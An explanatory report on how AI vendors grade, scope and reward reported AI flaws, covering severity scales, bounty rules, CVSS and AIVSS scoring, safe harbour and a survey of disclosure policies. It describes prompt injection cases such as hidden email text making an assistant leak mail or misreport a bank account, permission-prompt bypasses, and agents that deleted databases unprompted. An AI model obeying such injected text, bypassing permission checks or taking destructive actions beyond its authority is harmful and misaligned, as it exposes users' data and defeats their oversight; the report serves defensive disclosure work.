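SB 53 requires developers of very large models to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law's definition of these incidents centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. It includes a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A leaked customer list would not meet this definition, nor would many of the unauthorised actions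 that agents have taken when no attacker was involved.

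## How vendors grade the severity of an AI flaw

Reporting laws mostly depend on harm that has already happened, but when a researcher reports a flaw that nobody has exploited, the vendor has to estimate what an attacker could do with it. The resulting grade affects how soon engineers work on the flaw. Microsoft prioritises the top two of its four grades, Critical and Important.

The grade can also determine whether a report earns anything. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a grade of Moderate or higher. For a hacking event in early 2026, Microsoft accepted only Critical and Important flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

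### Injections: graded by their result

Microsoft has a separate severity scale for AI systems. A prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click at least once, it is Important. Reviewers also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit. The same two grades apply to input perturbation, in which an attacker alters a valid input, such as a photograph, so that the model misreads it.

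Microsoft gives no severity grade to an injection that only changes the model's output. It calls this a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately, under its principles for responsible AI.

This distinction can lead vendors to underrate some attacks. Suppose hidden text in an email makes an assistant give the wrong bank account number when it summarises a supplier's invoice. The flaw seems to count as a content issue because the assistant has leaked nothing and taken no action, but an employee who relies on the summary may pay a thief.

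The original version of the scale would have graded this case as more severe. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the post that introduced the scale, gave higher grades to manipulated output that other users saw directly or that affected decisions about them. It also explained that inserting text into a prompt is not a vulnerability in itself. An instruction that makes the model perform a completely different task counts, but irrelevant text doesn't. Microsoft excluded manipulated output that only the attacker sees, and its Copilot programme still excludes injections that affect nobody but the attacker.

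Attackers can also tamper with a model during training, which is known as poisoning. Microsoft grades this Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or produces content they see, and Low if it affects only the attacker. Microsoft can therefore grade output shown to other users as Critical if it results from poisoning, but as a content issue if it results from an injection, possibly because a poisoned model may affect everyone who uses it. The status of this category is unclear because Microsoft removed it from the Copilot reward table in September 2025, saying it wanted the table to match the severity scale, but the scale still included poisoning in June 2026.

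All these grades are for flaws that an attacker could exploit, so they do not cover an agent that deletes a database on its own, as happened at PocketOS.

### Inference attacks: graded by the data

In an inference attack, someone uses a model's normal interface to work out information that the model does not openly reveal. For example, an attacker might submit guesses at a medical record and use the model's responses to judge whether the record was in its training data. Microsoft grades these attacks mainly by how sensitive the information is. It counts them only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident in the inference, but it does not set a numerical threshold.

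| What the attacker works out | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| A sensitive detail of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| The contents of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |
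| Another user's input | Important | Low | Low |
| The system prompt | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

Only theft of a confidential model is rated Critical. This includes using the model's answers to build a working equivalent without seeing the original's weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

A flaw that reveals another user's confidential input is rated Important at most, but a prompt injection that leaks another user's data without a click is rated Critical. If a crafted question makes a model reveal what another customer typed, a reviewer could arguably use either grade, although the harm to that customer is the same.

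The table covers only what an attacker infers through the model. If someone copies the weights from a badly configured storage account, Microsoft classifies the flaw under its ordinary category for information disclosure.

### Three sample reports

Suppose a researcher sends Microsoft three reports about a mail assistant.

In the first case, an email contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant sends a confidential message to the researcher's server. This is Critical because the victim didn't have to click anything. EchoLeak worked similarly, and TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* describes it as a critical-severity bug.

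The second report describes a similar email, but the assistant puts the confidential text into a link, and the data leaves only if the user clicks it. Microsoft grades this flaw Important. A flaw that needs three clicks gets the same grade, although Microsoft may refuse a reward if an attack requires "extensive or unlikely user actions". Clicks are a rough measure of difficulty, because many people would probably click a link labelled as an invoice if it appeared in an answer from their own assistant.

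In the third report, the researcher persuades the assistant to reveal its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Microsoft treats this as out of scope, however sensitive the prompt is. Google's abuse programme has accepted such reports if the extracted text contains sensitive information. The difference would matter if a developer had left a password in the prompt. If that password gave access to other people's data, the researcher might do better to show Microsoft that access, which would be a flaw in its own right.

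### Impact and probability at Google

Under Google's rules for abuse risks, reviewers rate impact and probability separately as high, medium or low. Impact covers privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, as well as the number of people at risk. Probability depends partly on what the attacker needs first, such as a victim's ID or earlier access to their device, and partly on how likely the victim is to notice the attack.

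The two ratings together determine the reward range. An attack with high impact and low probability earns the same as one with low impact and high probability, or one rated medium on both.

Under this method, the one-click mail leak would probably score lower on probability but not on impact, and it could still rank high if the assistant had millions of users. Microsoft's scale has no separate measure of the number of people at risk. Google's programme also covers injections into tools whose output is used for decisions that directly affect victims, so the false bank account number would probably qualify.

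These rules predate Google's separate reward programme for AI flaws, which began in October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that the newer programme has eight categories, the most serious being an attack that changes a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". According to SecurityWeek, the maximum reward also depends on the product. Google offers more for changing a victim's data than for stealing it in flagship products, but the same maximum for both in standard products. Microsoft gives theft and unauthorised actions the same grade in every product.

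### What CVSS captures badly

Vendors' own grades are hard to compare, so the industry also uses CVSS. Anthropic gave Guan's attack on its code-review agent a score of 9.4, which suggests that it uses CVSS for at least some reports.

An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, and a formula converts the answers into a CVSS score. The questions include whether the attacker can work over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to take part, and what damage it does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. OWASP explains that in version 4.0 the assessor answers the damage questions twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it. By convention, a score of 9.0 or more is Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, and anything lower is Low.

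None of these questions covers how often an attack works. Complexity can only be rated low or high, so an injection that succeeds on 90% of attempts could get the same rating as one that succeeds on 15%. Assessors also have to decide for themselves whether a model's randomness counts as complexity.

The other difficulty is that the damage a flaw can do varies by customer. In conventional software, the program's own permissions limit that damage, but an agent's reach depends on the tools each customer has connected. The same injection might expose a calendar at one company and a payment system at another. OWASP advises assessors to count every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools, delegated permissions and contacts with other agents. A single company can do this, but a vendor publishing one score for all its customers has to assume either a typical set of tools or the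 worst case.

Assessors can score the same flaw differently. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both assumed an attack over the network that needs no privileges or user action, so they must have differed over the attack's complexity, its damage or how far it could spread.

### OWASP's adjustment for agents

OWASP is developing a system called AIVSS, now at version 0.8, that raises a CVSS score to reflect what the agent can do. The assessor rates ten properties of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include its freedom to act without approval, the power of its tools, its long-term memory and how much its behaviour varies. The formula is:

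AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS 4.0 score and F is the sum of the ten ratings. T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 if the agent has weak protections or none, and falls to 0.67 if it has strong, tested ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a public relations agent consults, and the agent then leaks internal information. The CVSS score is 5.8 and the ten ratings add up to 7.5. With a demonstration available and no protections, the agent's properties add 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1 points. This raises the score to 8.9 and moves the flaw from Medium to High. When most of a score comes from this addition, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's tools, memory or autonomy instead of concentrating on a patch.

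The formula gives little weight to what an agent can reach. If a flaw has a CVSS score of 7.0, raising the rating for tools from 0 to 1 adds only 0.3 points, because tools are one of ten equally weighted factors. The assessor can also count connected systems in the CVSS score, but then has to recalculate it for each customer.

AIVSS does not measure an attack's success rate. Its rating for variable behaviour describes the agent, and more variation raises the score. Two injections against the same agent could therefore get identical scores even if one worked on 5% of attempts and the other on 95%.

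The adjustment also makes it harder to decide which flaw to fix first. Of OWASP's first six worked examples, two are Critical under CVSS and five are Critical under AIVSS. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate major risks and assumed no effective protections, so scores for ordinary reports might be more spread out. Strong protections would reduce the first example's score from 9.9 to 6.6, but OWASP describes the size of that reduction as provisional.

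### OpenAI's 50% rule

A hijacking attack must succeed at least 50% of the time to qualify for OpenAI's safety bounty. The company has not published how many trials this requires or what counts as a trial.

Whether some reports are accepted could depend on which sessions the reviewer counts. Suppose a mail agent retrieves a hostile email in 60% of sessions and follows its instructions in 70% of those. The attack succeeds in 42% of all sessions, which is too low to be accepted, but a reviewer who counted only the sessions in which the agent retrieved the email would get 70% and accept it.

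The number of trials matters too. In ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 40% reaches five successes 37% of the time, so it may pass by luck. An attack with a true rate of 60% falls short 17% of the time. A larger test makes both errors much rarer, if the trials are independent:

| True success rate | Chance of passing with 10 trials | Chance of passing with 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
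| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

A reviewer who ran 100 five-minute trials one at a time would need more than eight hours. Researchers can also select their evidence. If an attack works 40% of the time, a researcher could run three sets of ten trials and submit the best set, which would have a 75% chance of containing at least five successes. OpenAI would have to run its own trials to detect this.

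The threshold helps triage mainly by making reports easy to check. An attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a reviewer can quickly confirm that it is real. Engineers can also test a repair more easily, because an attack that still worked half the time would fail ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

But an attacker can try more than once. If an attack works 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Seven attempts give a better than 50% chance, and sending another email takes almost no effort. Repeated attempts on one person may not be independent, since a filter that blocks the first message may block the rest. Attempts on many people with different mailboxes and requests are probably closer to independent.

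The threshold also doesn't depend on the amount of damage. An attack that copies a whole mailbox 45% of the time would not qualify, while one that leaks a single confidential message 55% of the time could. Under Google's method, the greater impact of the first attack could compensate for its lower probability.

An attack's success rate can also change after the report. Better wording of the attack or a model update could raise it from 10% to 60%, and a vendor that had discarded the original report would have lost an early warning.

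## What the main vendors' programmes pay for

A vendor pays for a flaw, however severe, only if its bounty programme covers the product and accepts that kind of flaw. The largest AI vendors all run such programmes, but they differ in what they cover, and their highest advertised rewards often go to conventional bugs.

| Programme | Products | AI flaws accepted | Main exclusions | Proof required | Rewards | Date of rules |
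|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI | Search, Gemini, Workspace and other AI products, in three tiers | Unauthorised changes to a victim's data, data theft, model theft and others | Jailbreaks, direct injections, alignment issues | A clear security impact, for the top category | $500 to $30,000 | October 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot | The consumer assistant on the web, Windows, phones, WhatsApp and Telegram | Injections and inference attacks graded Moderate or higher | Injections that affect only the attacker, system prompt leaks, content issues | Works on the latest version; conversation ID requested | $100 to $30,000 | 20 October 2026 |
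| Microsoft 365 Copilot (event only) | The workplace assistant in Outlook, Teams, Word and other programs | The same, graded Important or Critical | The same, plus badly designed agents that users build | The same | $250 to $30,000 | February to April 2026 |
| OpenAI security | ChatGPT, Codex, the API platform and others | Model behaviour only if it directly affects security | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | A verifiable security impact | Up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Rewards: November 2026 |
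| OpenAI safety | Atlas, Codex, Operator, connectors and other agent tools | Agent hijacking, data theft, other harmful actions | Jailbreaks, general policy bypasses | 50% success for hijacking; plausible, material harm for other actions | Up to $7,500 | March 2026 |
| Anthropic | Infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Flaws in the software around the model | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | No general range in the policy; $100 for some reports | 7 May 2026 |

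The exclusions in the row for OpenAI's security programme come from rules OpenAI published when its top reward was $20,000. The company has since changed its rewards twice, so some details may be out of date.

### Injections and jailbreaks

None of these programmes pays for ordinary jailbreaks. In its older security rules, OpenAI said that model safety problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It asked people to report them through a separate form so that its researchers could use them to improve the model. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports by email, and Microsoft accepts reports of content problems through its normal reporting portal under the heading "AI derived harm". Some vendors run private programmes that pay invited researchers to look for jailbreaks.

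Whether vendors pay for a flaw seems to depend more on who is harmed than on whether a programmer can fix it, which OpenAI's explanation doesn't fully account for. An indirect injection can be as hard to fix as a jailbreak, since both exploit how the model handles text, but vendors will pay for an injection that harms someone other than the attacker.

The exclusion in Google's bug-bounty programme concerns direct prompt injections, a detail that two news reports leave out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that prompt injections are out of scope, while TechRadar lists them among the flaws the programme covers.

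Google's criteria for AI reports had made a similar distinction two years earlier. They accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the victim's account or belongings, but excluded jailbreaks in the researcher's own session (Google, 2023). The top category in Google's newer programme, "rogue actions", would probably cover the calendar attack on Gemini, which added an event to the victim's account. A researcher who typed the same instructions into their own Gemini session would not be eligible for a reward.

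Anthropic limits its programme to flaws in infrastructure and code, and excludes "issues related to model content and responses". This distinction is harder to apply to agents. If a web page tricks Claude Code into running a command, the model's response is part of the attack, but so is any failure in the software that should have asked the user for permission. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass that permission request, so a researcher who reports a prompt injection has a better case if they can identify a check in the software that failed.

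### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI divides reports between a security programme, which covers conventional vulnerabilities, and a safety programme it opened in March 2026. The safety programme accepts problems that could cause real harm even if they don't meet the usual definition of a vulnerability.

Besides reports of hijacked agents, OpenAI accepts reports that one of its agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else that could plausibly cause material harm. This could cover an agent that exceeds its authority when no attacker is involved. The researcher would still have to reproduce the behaviour, which might be difficult in a case like the Replit deletion.

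Other categories have little to do with agents. OpenAI pays for reports of model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and of ways to evade account suspensions or the controls that limit automated use. Such evasion could matter to people who never use an OpenAI product, because suspending a criminal's account achieves little if the criminal can return immediately.

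Researchers choose whether to send a report to OpenAI's safety or security programme, but staff from both programmes sort submissions and can move them between the two. OpenAI says the placement depends on the report's scope and which team owns the problem. If hidden text on a web page makes ChatGPT's agent send out a user's mail, the report belongs in the safety programme. If the agent could also open another customer's mailbox because a connector failed to check permissions, that part belongs in the security programme, which handles access to data beyond a user's authorisation.

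The choice of programme can make a large difference to the reward. When OpenAI's safety programme opened, SecurityWeek reported a maximum of $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues. The security programme now pays up to $30,000, before bonuses, for a critical flaw in a core product, and more for an exceptional one. A user whose mail leaks suffers the same harm in either case. The difference may reflect how confident OpenAI is that it can fix each kind of problem, but it gives researchers a reason to look for conventional security bugs.

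### What the highest rewards are for

Microsoft also pays less for attacks on the model than for the most serious conventional bugs. Its Copilot programme pays the advertised maximum of $30,000 only for Critical flaws that let an attacker inject program code or exploit the way the service unpacks untrusted data. Microsoft classes prompt injection as "inference manipulation", for which it normally pays up to $8,000 for a Critical flaw, $4,000 for an Important one and $1,000 for a Moderate one. It can exceed these amounts at its discretion. Microsoft began paying for Moderate flaws in this programme in February 2025.

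If a report qualifies under more than one heading, Microsoft pays only the highest award. An injection that leaks private data might therefore earn $12,000 if Microsoft accepts it as critical information disclosure. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the normal amount, so one describing a critical injection would earn $800.

Google's highest rewards are for attacks through the AI product itself. SecurityWeek gives these maximum amounts before bonuses:

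- An attack that changes a victim's account or data earns up to $20,000 in a flagship product and $15,000 in a standard one.
- The theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in either tier, and $10,000 in the remaining products.

Google's flagship products are Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace programs. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists the development platform AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and less central Workspace programs among the non-flagship products. It also says Google pays at most $5,000 for reporting a way to steal a model or use an AI product to make phishing easier. Bonuses for unusually good or original reports can raise the top award to $30,000.

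Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would pay different amounts for the same prompt injection. Suppose an email makes an in-scope assistant send a private message to an attacker without the user clicking anything. Google would pay up to $15,000 before bonuses if the assistant is a flagship product. Microsoft's normal maximum would be $8,000 or $12,000, depending on the category, and OpenAI's would be $7,500 if the attack worked at least half the time. Anthropic's policy does not give enough information to estimate its payment.

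OpenAI raised its security rewards on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The highest base reward, for exceptional findings, stayed at $100,000. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* had announced the increase to that figure, from $20,000, in March 2025.

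The larger headline figure comes from bonuses. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the example of a flaw that exposes users' messages. The $100,000 base is multiplied by 1.30 because the feature is new and by 1.15 because the report is very good. A further multiplier rewards a researcher in the top loyalty tier, and brings the total to $171,925. This last multiplier must also be 1.15:

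$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives another OpenAI example with the same bonuses, in which the reward for taking over a ChatGPT account with one click would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure is the $30,000 base with all three multipliers applied. A newcomer with an equally good report on an older feature would earn $34,500 if the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing. Both totals are illustrations, and OpenAI has not said that it paid either.

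Actual payments can be much smaller than the maximum. Before the increase, Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let it read private chats, according to Punto Informatico. Google received more than 140 reports in the first year of its AI bounties and paid just over $50,000, according to its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led a product team to act. If all the money went to those reports, the average was a little over $2,000. Google has since created a separate AI programme, so average payments may have risen.

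GitHub, unlike OpenAI, has cut rewards for most researchers. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that a critical flaw has earned a fixed $10,000 in the public programme since 27 July, down from at least $20,000. Members of a permanent invitation-only group earn $30,000 or more for the same flaw. Researchers can qualify with one critical finding, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings, but GitHub has not promised to invite everyone who qualifies. The new rates cover all its products, so they don't show how GitHub values AI flaws.

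### New features and weaknesses the vendor already knows about

The age of a feature can raise or lower the payment. OpenAI pays extra for flaws in recent features and plans short campaigns with separate bonus funds. Anthropic treats products in beta or research preview as non-core for the first month after release. It also treats GitHub Actions in its covered projects as non-core unless the researcher shows an effect on a core asset. This rule might apply to Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review, the agent that checks pull requests, if somebody reported it now.

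A vendor has reason not to pay full bounties for bugs in previews, because its own staff may still be finding the obvious ones and it would pay outsiders for many of the same bugs. But customers can connect a preview agent to real mail or code from the first day. OpenAI's bonus probably protects these early users better, because it directs researchers to new features while their weaknesses are least understood.

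Vendors also limit payments for groups of related flaws. Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs certain commands, and researchers have found ways to bypass this prompt. Anthropic is working on a broader fix. It still welcomes new reports, but warns that it will probably close them as duplicates if the fix covers them, so a researcher who proves that a new bypass works may not be paid. Microsoft has a similar exclusion for types of flaw for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations".

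Anthropic pays a single bounty for multiple vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. Without such a rule, a vendor could pay repeatedly for different wordings of one attack. However, almost any two prompt injection attacks could be attributed to the model's failure to separate instructions from data. If Anthropic applied the rule that broadly, only the first successful injection would earn a bounty. Treating each failed software check as a separate cause would give researchers more reason to keep looking.

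The duplicate rule is easier to defend when a repair is nearly finished. Outside researchers can't see how far the repair has progressed or which bypasses it will stop, and Anthropic's policy gives no completion date. Until the repair is finished, someone with a serious bypass has less financial reason to report it.

Claude Code has a mode in which it can edit every file in its working folder without asking. Other programs on the computer may automatically run some of those files, such as a script that starts when a developer builds the project. An agent that can only edit files could therefore cause a command to run by editing one of these. Anthropic also does not count this as a vulnerability, because the user chose to turn on the mode.

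That position is reasonable for a developer who understands how editing can lead to running programs, but a less experienced user could easily assume that permission to edit does not include permission to run them. The exclusion affects only payment, so the agent can still do the damage. Anthropic pays $100, at its discretion, for a report that leads it to document a security risk, which gives people some incentive to report such misunderstandings. Microsoft's workplace Copilot event excluded flaws that the company could address through documentation alone.

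### Meta, Amazon and flaws in other companies' models

Meta's general bounty programme covers security and privacy flaws in its AI features, such as a way to extract training data. Amazon takes reports about its generative AI applications through its public programme, and in late 2025 it also invited selected researchers to test its Nova models privately. Both companies' public programmes concentrate on security flaws, as do the larger programmes in the table.

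Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, launched a programme called 0DIN in 2024 that buys reports of flaws in other companies' models. A researcher can sell it a jailbreak that the model's maker would accept only as unpaid feedback. The same jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and 0DIN can test it on all of them, whereas a vendor usually tests only its own products.

A buyer like 0DIN can't fix the model itself, so it has to pass the finding to the company that made it. That company may already have decided not to pay bounties for jailbreaks. A payment from 0DIN therefore doesn't mean that the vendor accepts the flaw or plans to fix it.

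### Deciding which products and tools are covered

Any programme needs a list of assets, the products and systems that researchers may test. For agents, a product's name may not be enough to identify what is covered. Microsoft covers its consumer Copilot when a researcher uses a personal account. The Copilot in Outlook and Teams, which EchoLeak and ReLeak attacked, is a separate product.

Microsoft offered a dedicated bounty for that workplace version from 17 February to 18 March 2026, and only to participants in its Zero Day Quest hacking event. Cato's researchers reported the ReLeak flaws in July and August, after the bounty had closed. Microsoft promises to consider every report for its other programmes, and a flaw that one programme doesn't cover can still earn an award under the company's standard policy. But a researcher who finds a similar flaw after the event can be less sure about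 the payment.

Customers can also build agents on Microsoft's platform. The event excluded flaws in agents that their creators had designed insecurely. This makes sense if a creator gave a public chatbot access to the payroll, because Microsoft can't repair every customer's design. Responsibility is less clear if Microsoft's default settings encouraged the mistake, and the researcher may then have to show that the default is at fault.

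The part of an agent that fails may belong to another company. An agent from one vendor might read mail through a second vendor's connector, with both relying on a third vendor's model. A flaw in the connector could then expose the mail even if the agent and model work as intended. Microsoft's programme covers third-party components in the Copilot service, but Microsoft tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's older security rules, a report about the model's responses alone would have earned nothing from OpenAI either.

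Researchers also need permission to test other companies' systems that an agent uses. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. OpenAI's safety programme covers the risks they create, but tests must comply with the terms of every third party involved. OpenAI's permission to attack its own agent does not extend to another company's mail server, even when the agent normally uses that server.

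Payment for flaws that involve more than one company can be low. If Anthropic coordinates a repair that another company carries out, it may pay the researcher $100, at its discretion. The researcher might earn more by reporting the flaw to that company, if it has a bounty. Anthropic promises not to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other vendors. This helps with attacks such as Guan's, which work on several companies' agents.

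### Test accounts and proof of harm

A researcher can demonstrate most prompt injections without risking anyone else's data by using two test accounts. The researcher fills one with invented confidential messages and sends it a hostile email or calendar invitation from the other. The researcher then asks the first account's assistant an ordinary question and records whether any of the messages are leaked.

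Microsoft asks researchers to include "MSOBB" in the names of their test accounts where possible. Anthropic requires them to use an email address from HackerOne, which hosts its programme, and to label each web request with their username. These markers help staff recognise authorised tests in their logs. In its older rules, OpenAI told researchers to use only their own accounts unless it gave permission, and to stop at once if a flaw exposed somebody else's information.

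Results from test accounts are weaker evidence when an attack depends on how people use an agent. An assistant may retrieve a hostile message almost every time from a mailbox of ten invented messages, but may never retrieve it from one with several years of mail. An account filled with realistic messages would be a fairer test. The vendor could also repeat the attack in its own larger test mailbox.

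Vendors differ in how they ask researchers to prove the harm. Microsoft requires a reproducible flaw, wants it to work on the latest version, and asks for the conversation ID, which a user can get by typing "/id" in Copilot. A model may respond differently the next time, but reviewers can use the ID to find the exact exchange the researcher saw if Microsoft has kept the record.

During the workplace Copilot event, researchers also had to mark the response with a thumbs-down and submit the ID as feedback. They then described how they expected the system to behave. That description matters because an agent's tool call may look normal in the log even if the user never requested it.

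Anthropic requires a working demonstration but tells researchers not to exploit a flaw further than necessary to prove it. In an injection test, sending one invented message could be enough. Copying a whole mailbox would show greater damage but be harder to justify if the account contained real mail. OpenAI's security programme pays 15% more for a reliable demonstration that helps engineers isolate the bug.

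### Safe harbour

Even a careful test can bypass a vendor's security controls, which may expose the researcher to a lawsuit or prosecution. Safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy covers only criminal cases, so researchers still need the vendor's promise for protection against a civil claim.

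Someone who tries to make a model produce dangerous instructions may break the vendor's terms of use without looking for a conventional security flaw, so a promise that covers only "security research" might not protect them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation, and that company policies often discouraged such evaluation.

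HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbour for AI research on 20 January. It covers good-faith tests of model behaviour, unintended output and ways around safety measures. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company can adopt it alone or alongside the platform's older standard for conventional systems. The older standard is on by default for new programmes, but a company has to opt in to the AI version.

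Adopting either one does not change a programme's scope. A vendor could promise not to sue over a jailbreak while still refusing to pay for it. Under its older security rules, OpenAI excluded model problems from its bounty but extended safe harbour to people who studied them within its policy.

HackerOne also recommends terms that would give researchers more certainty. Protection would apply automatically to good-faith research, and the company running the programme could neither decide alone whether the work was in good faith nor withdraw protection afterwards. These recommendations are useful for comparing policies, although HackerOne sells its platform to the companies that run these programmes and so benefits if more researchers take part.

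Anthropic's policy falls short of the second recommendation. The company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that complies with its rules, but it makes the final decision about what counts as good faith. It normally presumes good faith if a researcher follows the guidelines, which gives considerable protection in a straightforward case. A dispute is more likely when a test has an unexpected result, such as an agent opening a real customer's file that the researcher did not know it could reach.

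A vendor's promise also can't bind other companies. HotHardware's *OpenAI's Top Bug Bounty Skyrockets To $100K For Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that OpenAI would not commit to defending researchers against third-party claims, even for work done under its bounty programme. This is a particular problem when testing agents, because a realistic test may involve a mail provider, a code host and a connector from three different firms.

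GitHub's terms give researchers some protection from legal action by third parties. GitHub shares non-identifying details of a report with an affected third party only after notifying the researcher and getting the third party's commitment not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name or contact details only with the researcher's written permission. Anthropic also protects researchers' identities unless the law requires disclosure, but it may share details of the flaw with third parties as needed and does not promise to get such a commitment first.

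## A survey of 264 AI vendors' disclosure policies

Only a small part of the industry has detailed rules for AI flaws. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) of the University of Edinburgh examined what 264 AI companies tell outsiders about reporting flaws, using data collected up to August 2025. They published the final version at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*.

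They found that 36% of the companies had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and that only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

### How the researchers built the survey

Many companies advertise AI that their products barely use. To avoid sampling such companies, the researchers used product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, publishes for nine AI categories. The categories include foundation models, code assistants, chatbot platforms and data science platforms, but none is specifically for agents. The researchers counted each company once, under its most significant product.

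Piao and colleagues then looked for each company's disclosure policy through web searches, on the company's own site, on bug bounty platforms and in security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts. They found 168 policy documents. Of the other 96 companies, two may have shut down, and some may have had a reporting channel that the researchers missed. The researchers argue that someone with a flaw to report would probably have missed it too.

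Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws or products in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 units, each containing one idea, and two of them independently sorted a random 100 units into categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816. Kappa is 0 if two people agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always agree. If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.816 would mean that they agreed on about 85% of the units. This is good agreement, but one researcher sorted the remaining 322 units alone.

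The team retrieved older versions of the same 48 companies' policies from the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms' change logs, and found 205 changes related to AI.

### Who accepts reports

Of the 264 companies, 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% ran a disclosure programme without rewards. Another 8% (21 companies) provided only an email address or a similar contact. Ten of the bounties were private, so outsiders could not see what they covered.

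Piao and colleagues compare the share of AI companies that had any disclosure channel (64%) with the share of Fortune 100 companies that run bounties (72%). This understates the difference, because only bounties are counted for the Fortune 100, and 40% of the AI companies run them. However, Fortune 100 companies are among the largest in the United States, and many AI companies are young.

Only 8% of model providers had no disclosure channel, compared with 68% of companies whose main product was a data science platform. An outsider may find it harder to attack such a platform than a public chatbot. The overall figure of 36% is therefore a poor guide to companies that make agents.

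Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 agents available at the end of 2025 and found that 18 (60%) had a bug bounty or disclosure programme. The comparable figure in the Edinburgh survey is 56%, leaving out companies with only a contact address. The index is only a partial check on that figure because it counts products instead of companies, and includes only agents that attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent developer.

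Neither survey covers the many small companies that build an agent on somebody else's model. Piao and colleagues' preliminary look suggests that smaller vendors have not yet adopted rules for AI flaws, so 18% is probably too high for the market as a whole.

Policies that mentioned AI also tended to be more complete. For example, 67% included a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% committed to response times, compared with 31%. This is probably because companies with experienced security teams both mention AI and write more complete policies.

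### Which flaws the policies accept

The researchers found 140 statements that accepted or excluded a particular kind of AI flaw. The main results were:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of system security | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
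| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations (false output presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages come from the study's counts. Its introduction gives 17% for hallucinations, although one in seven is 14%.

The first row combines six kinds of breach, including unauthorised access to data and failures to check permissions. Every policy that mentioned either of those two accepted reports of it.

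The counts are so small that if two of the ten policies that accepted prompt injection had excluded it, the share accepting it would have fallen from 71% to 57%. The percentages also leave out companies that did not mention prompt injection. At most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%, explicitly accepted it, and most of the others stated no position.

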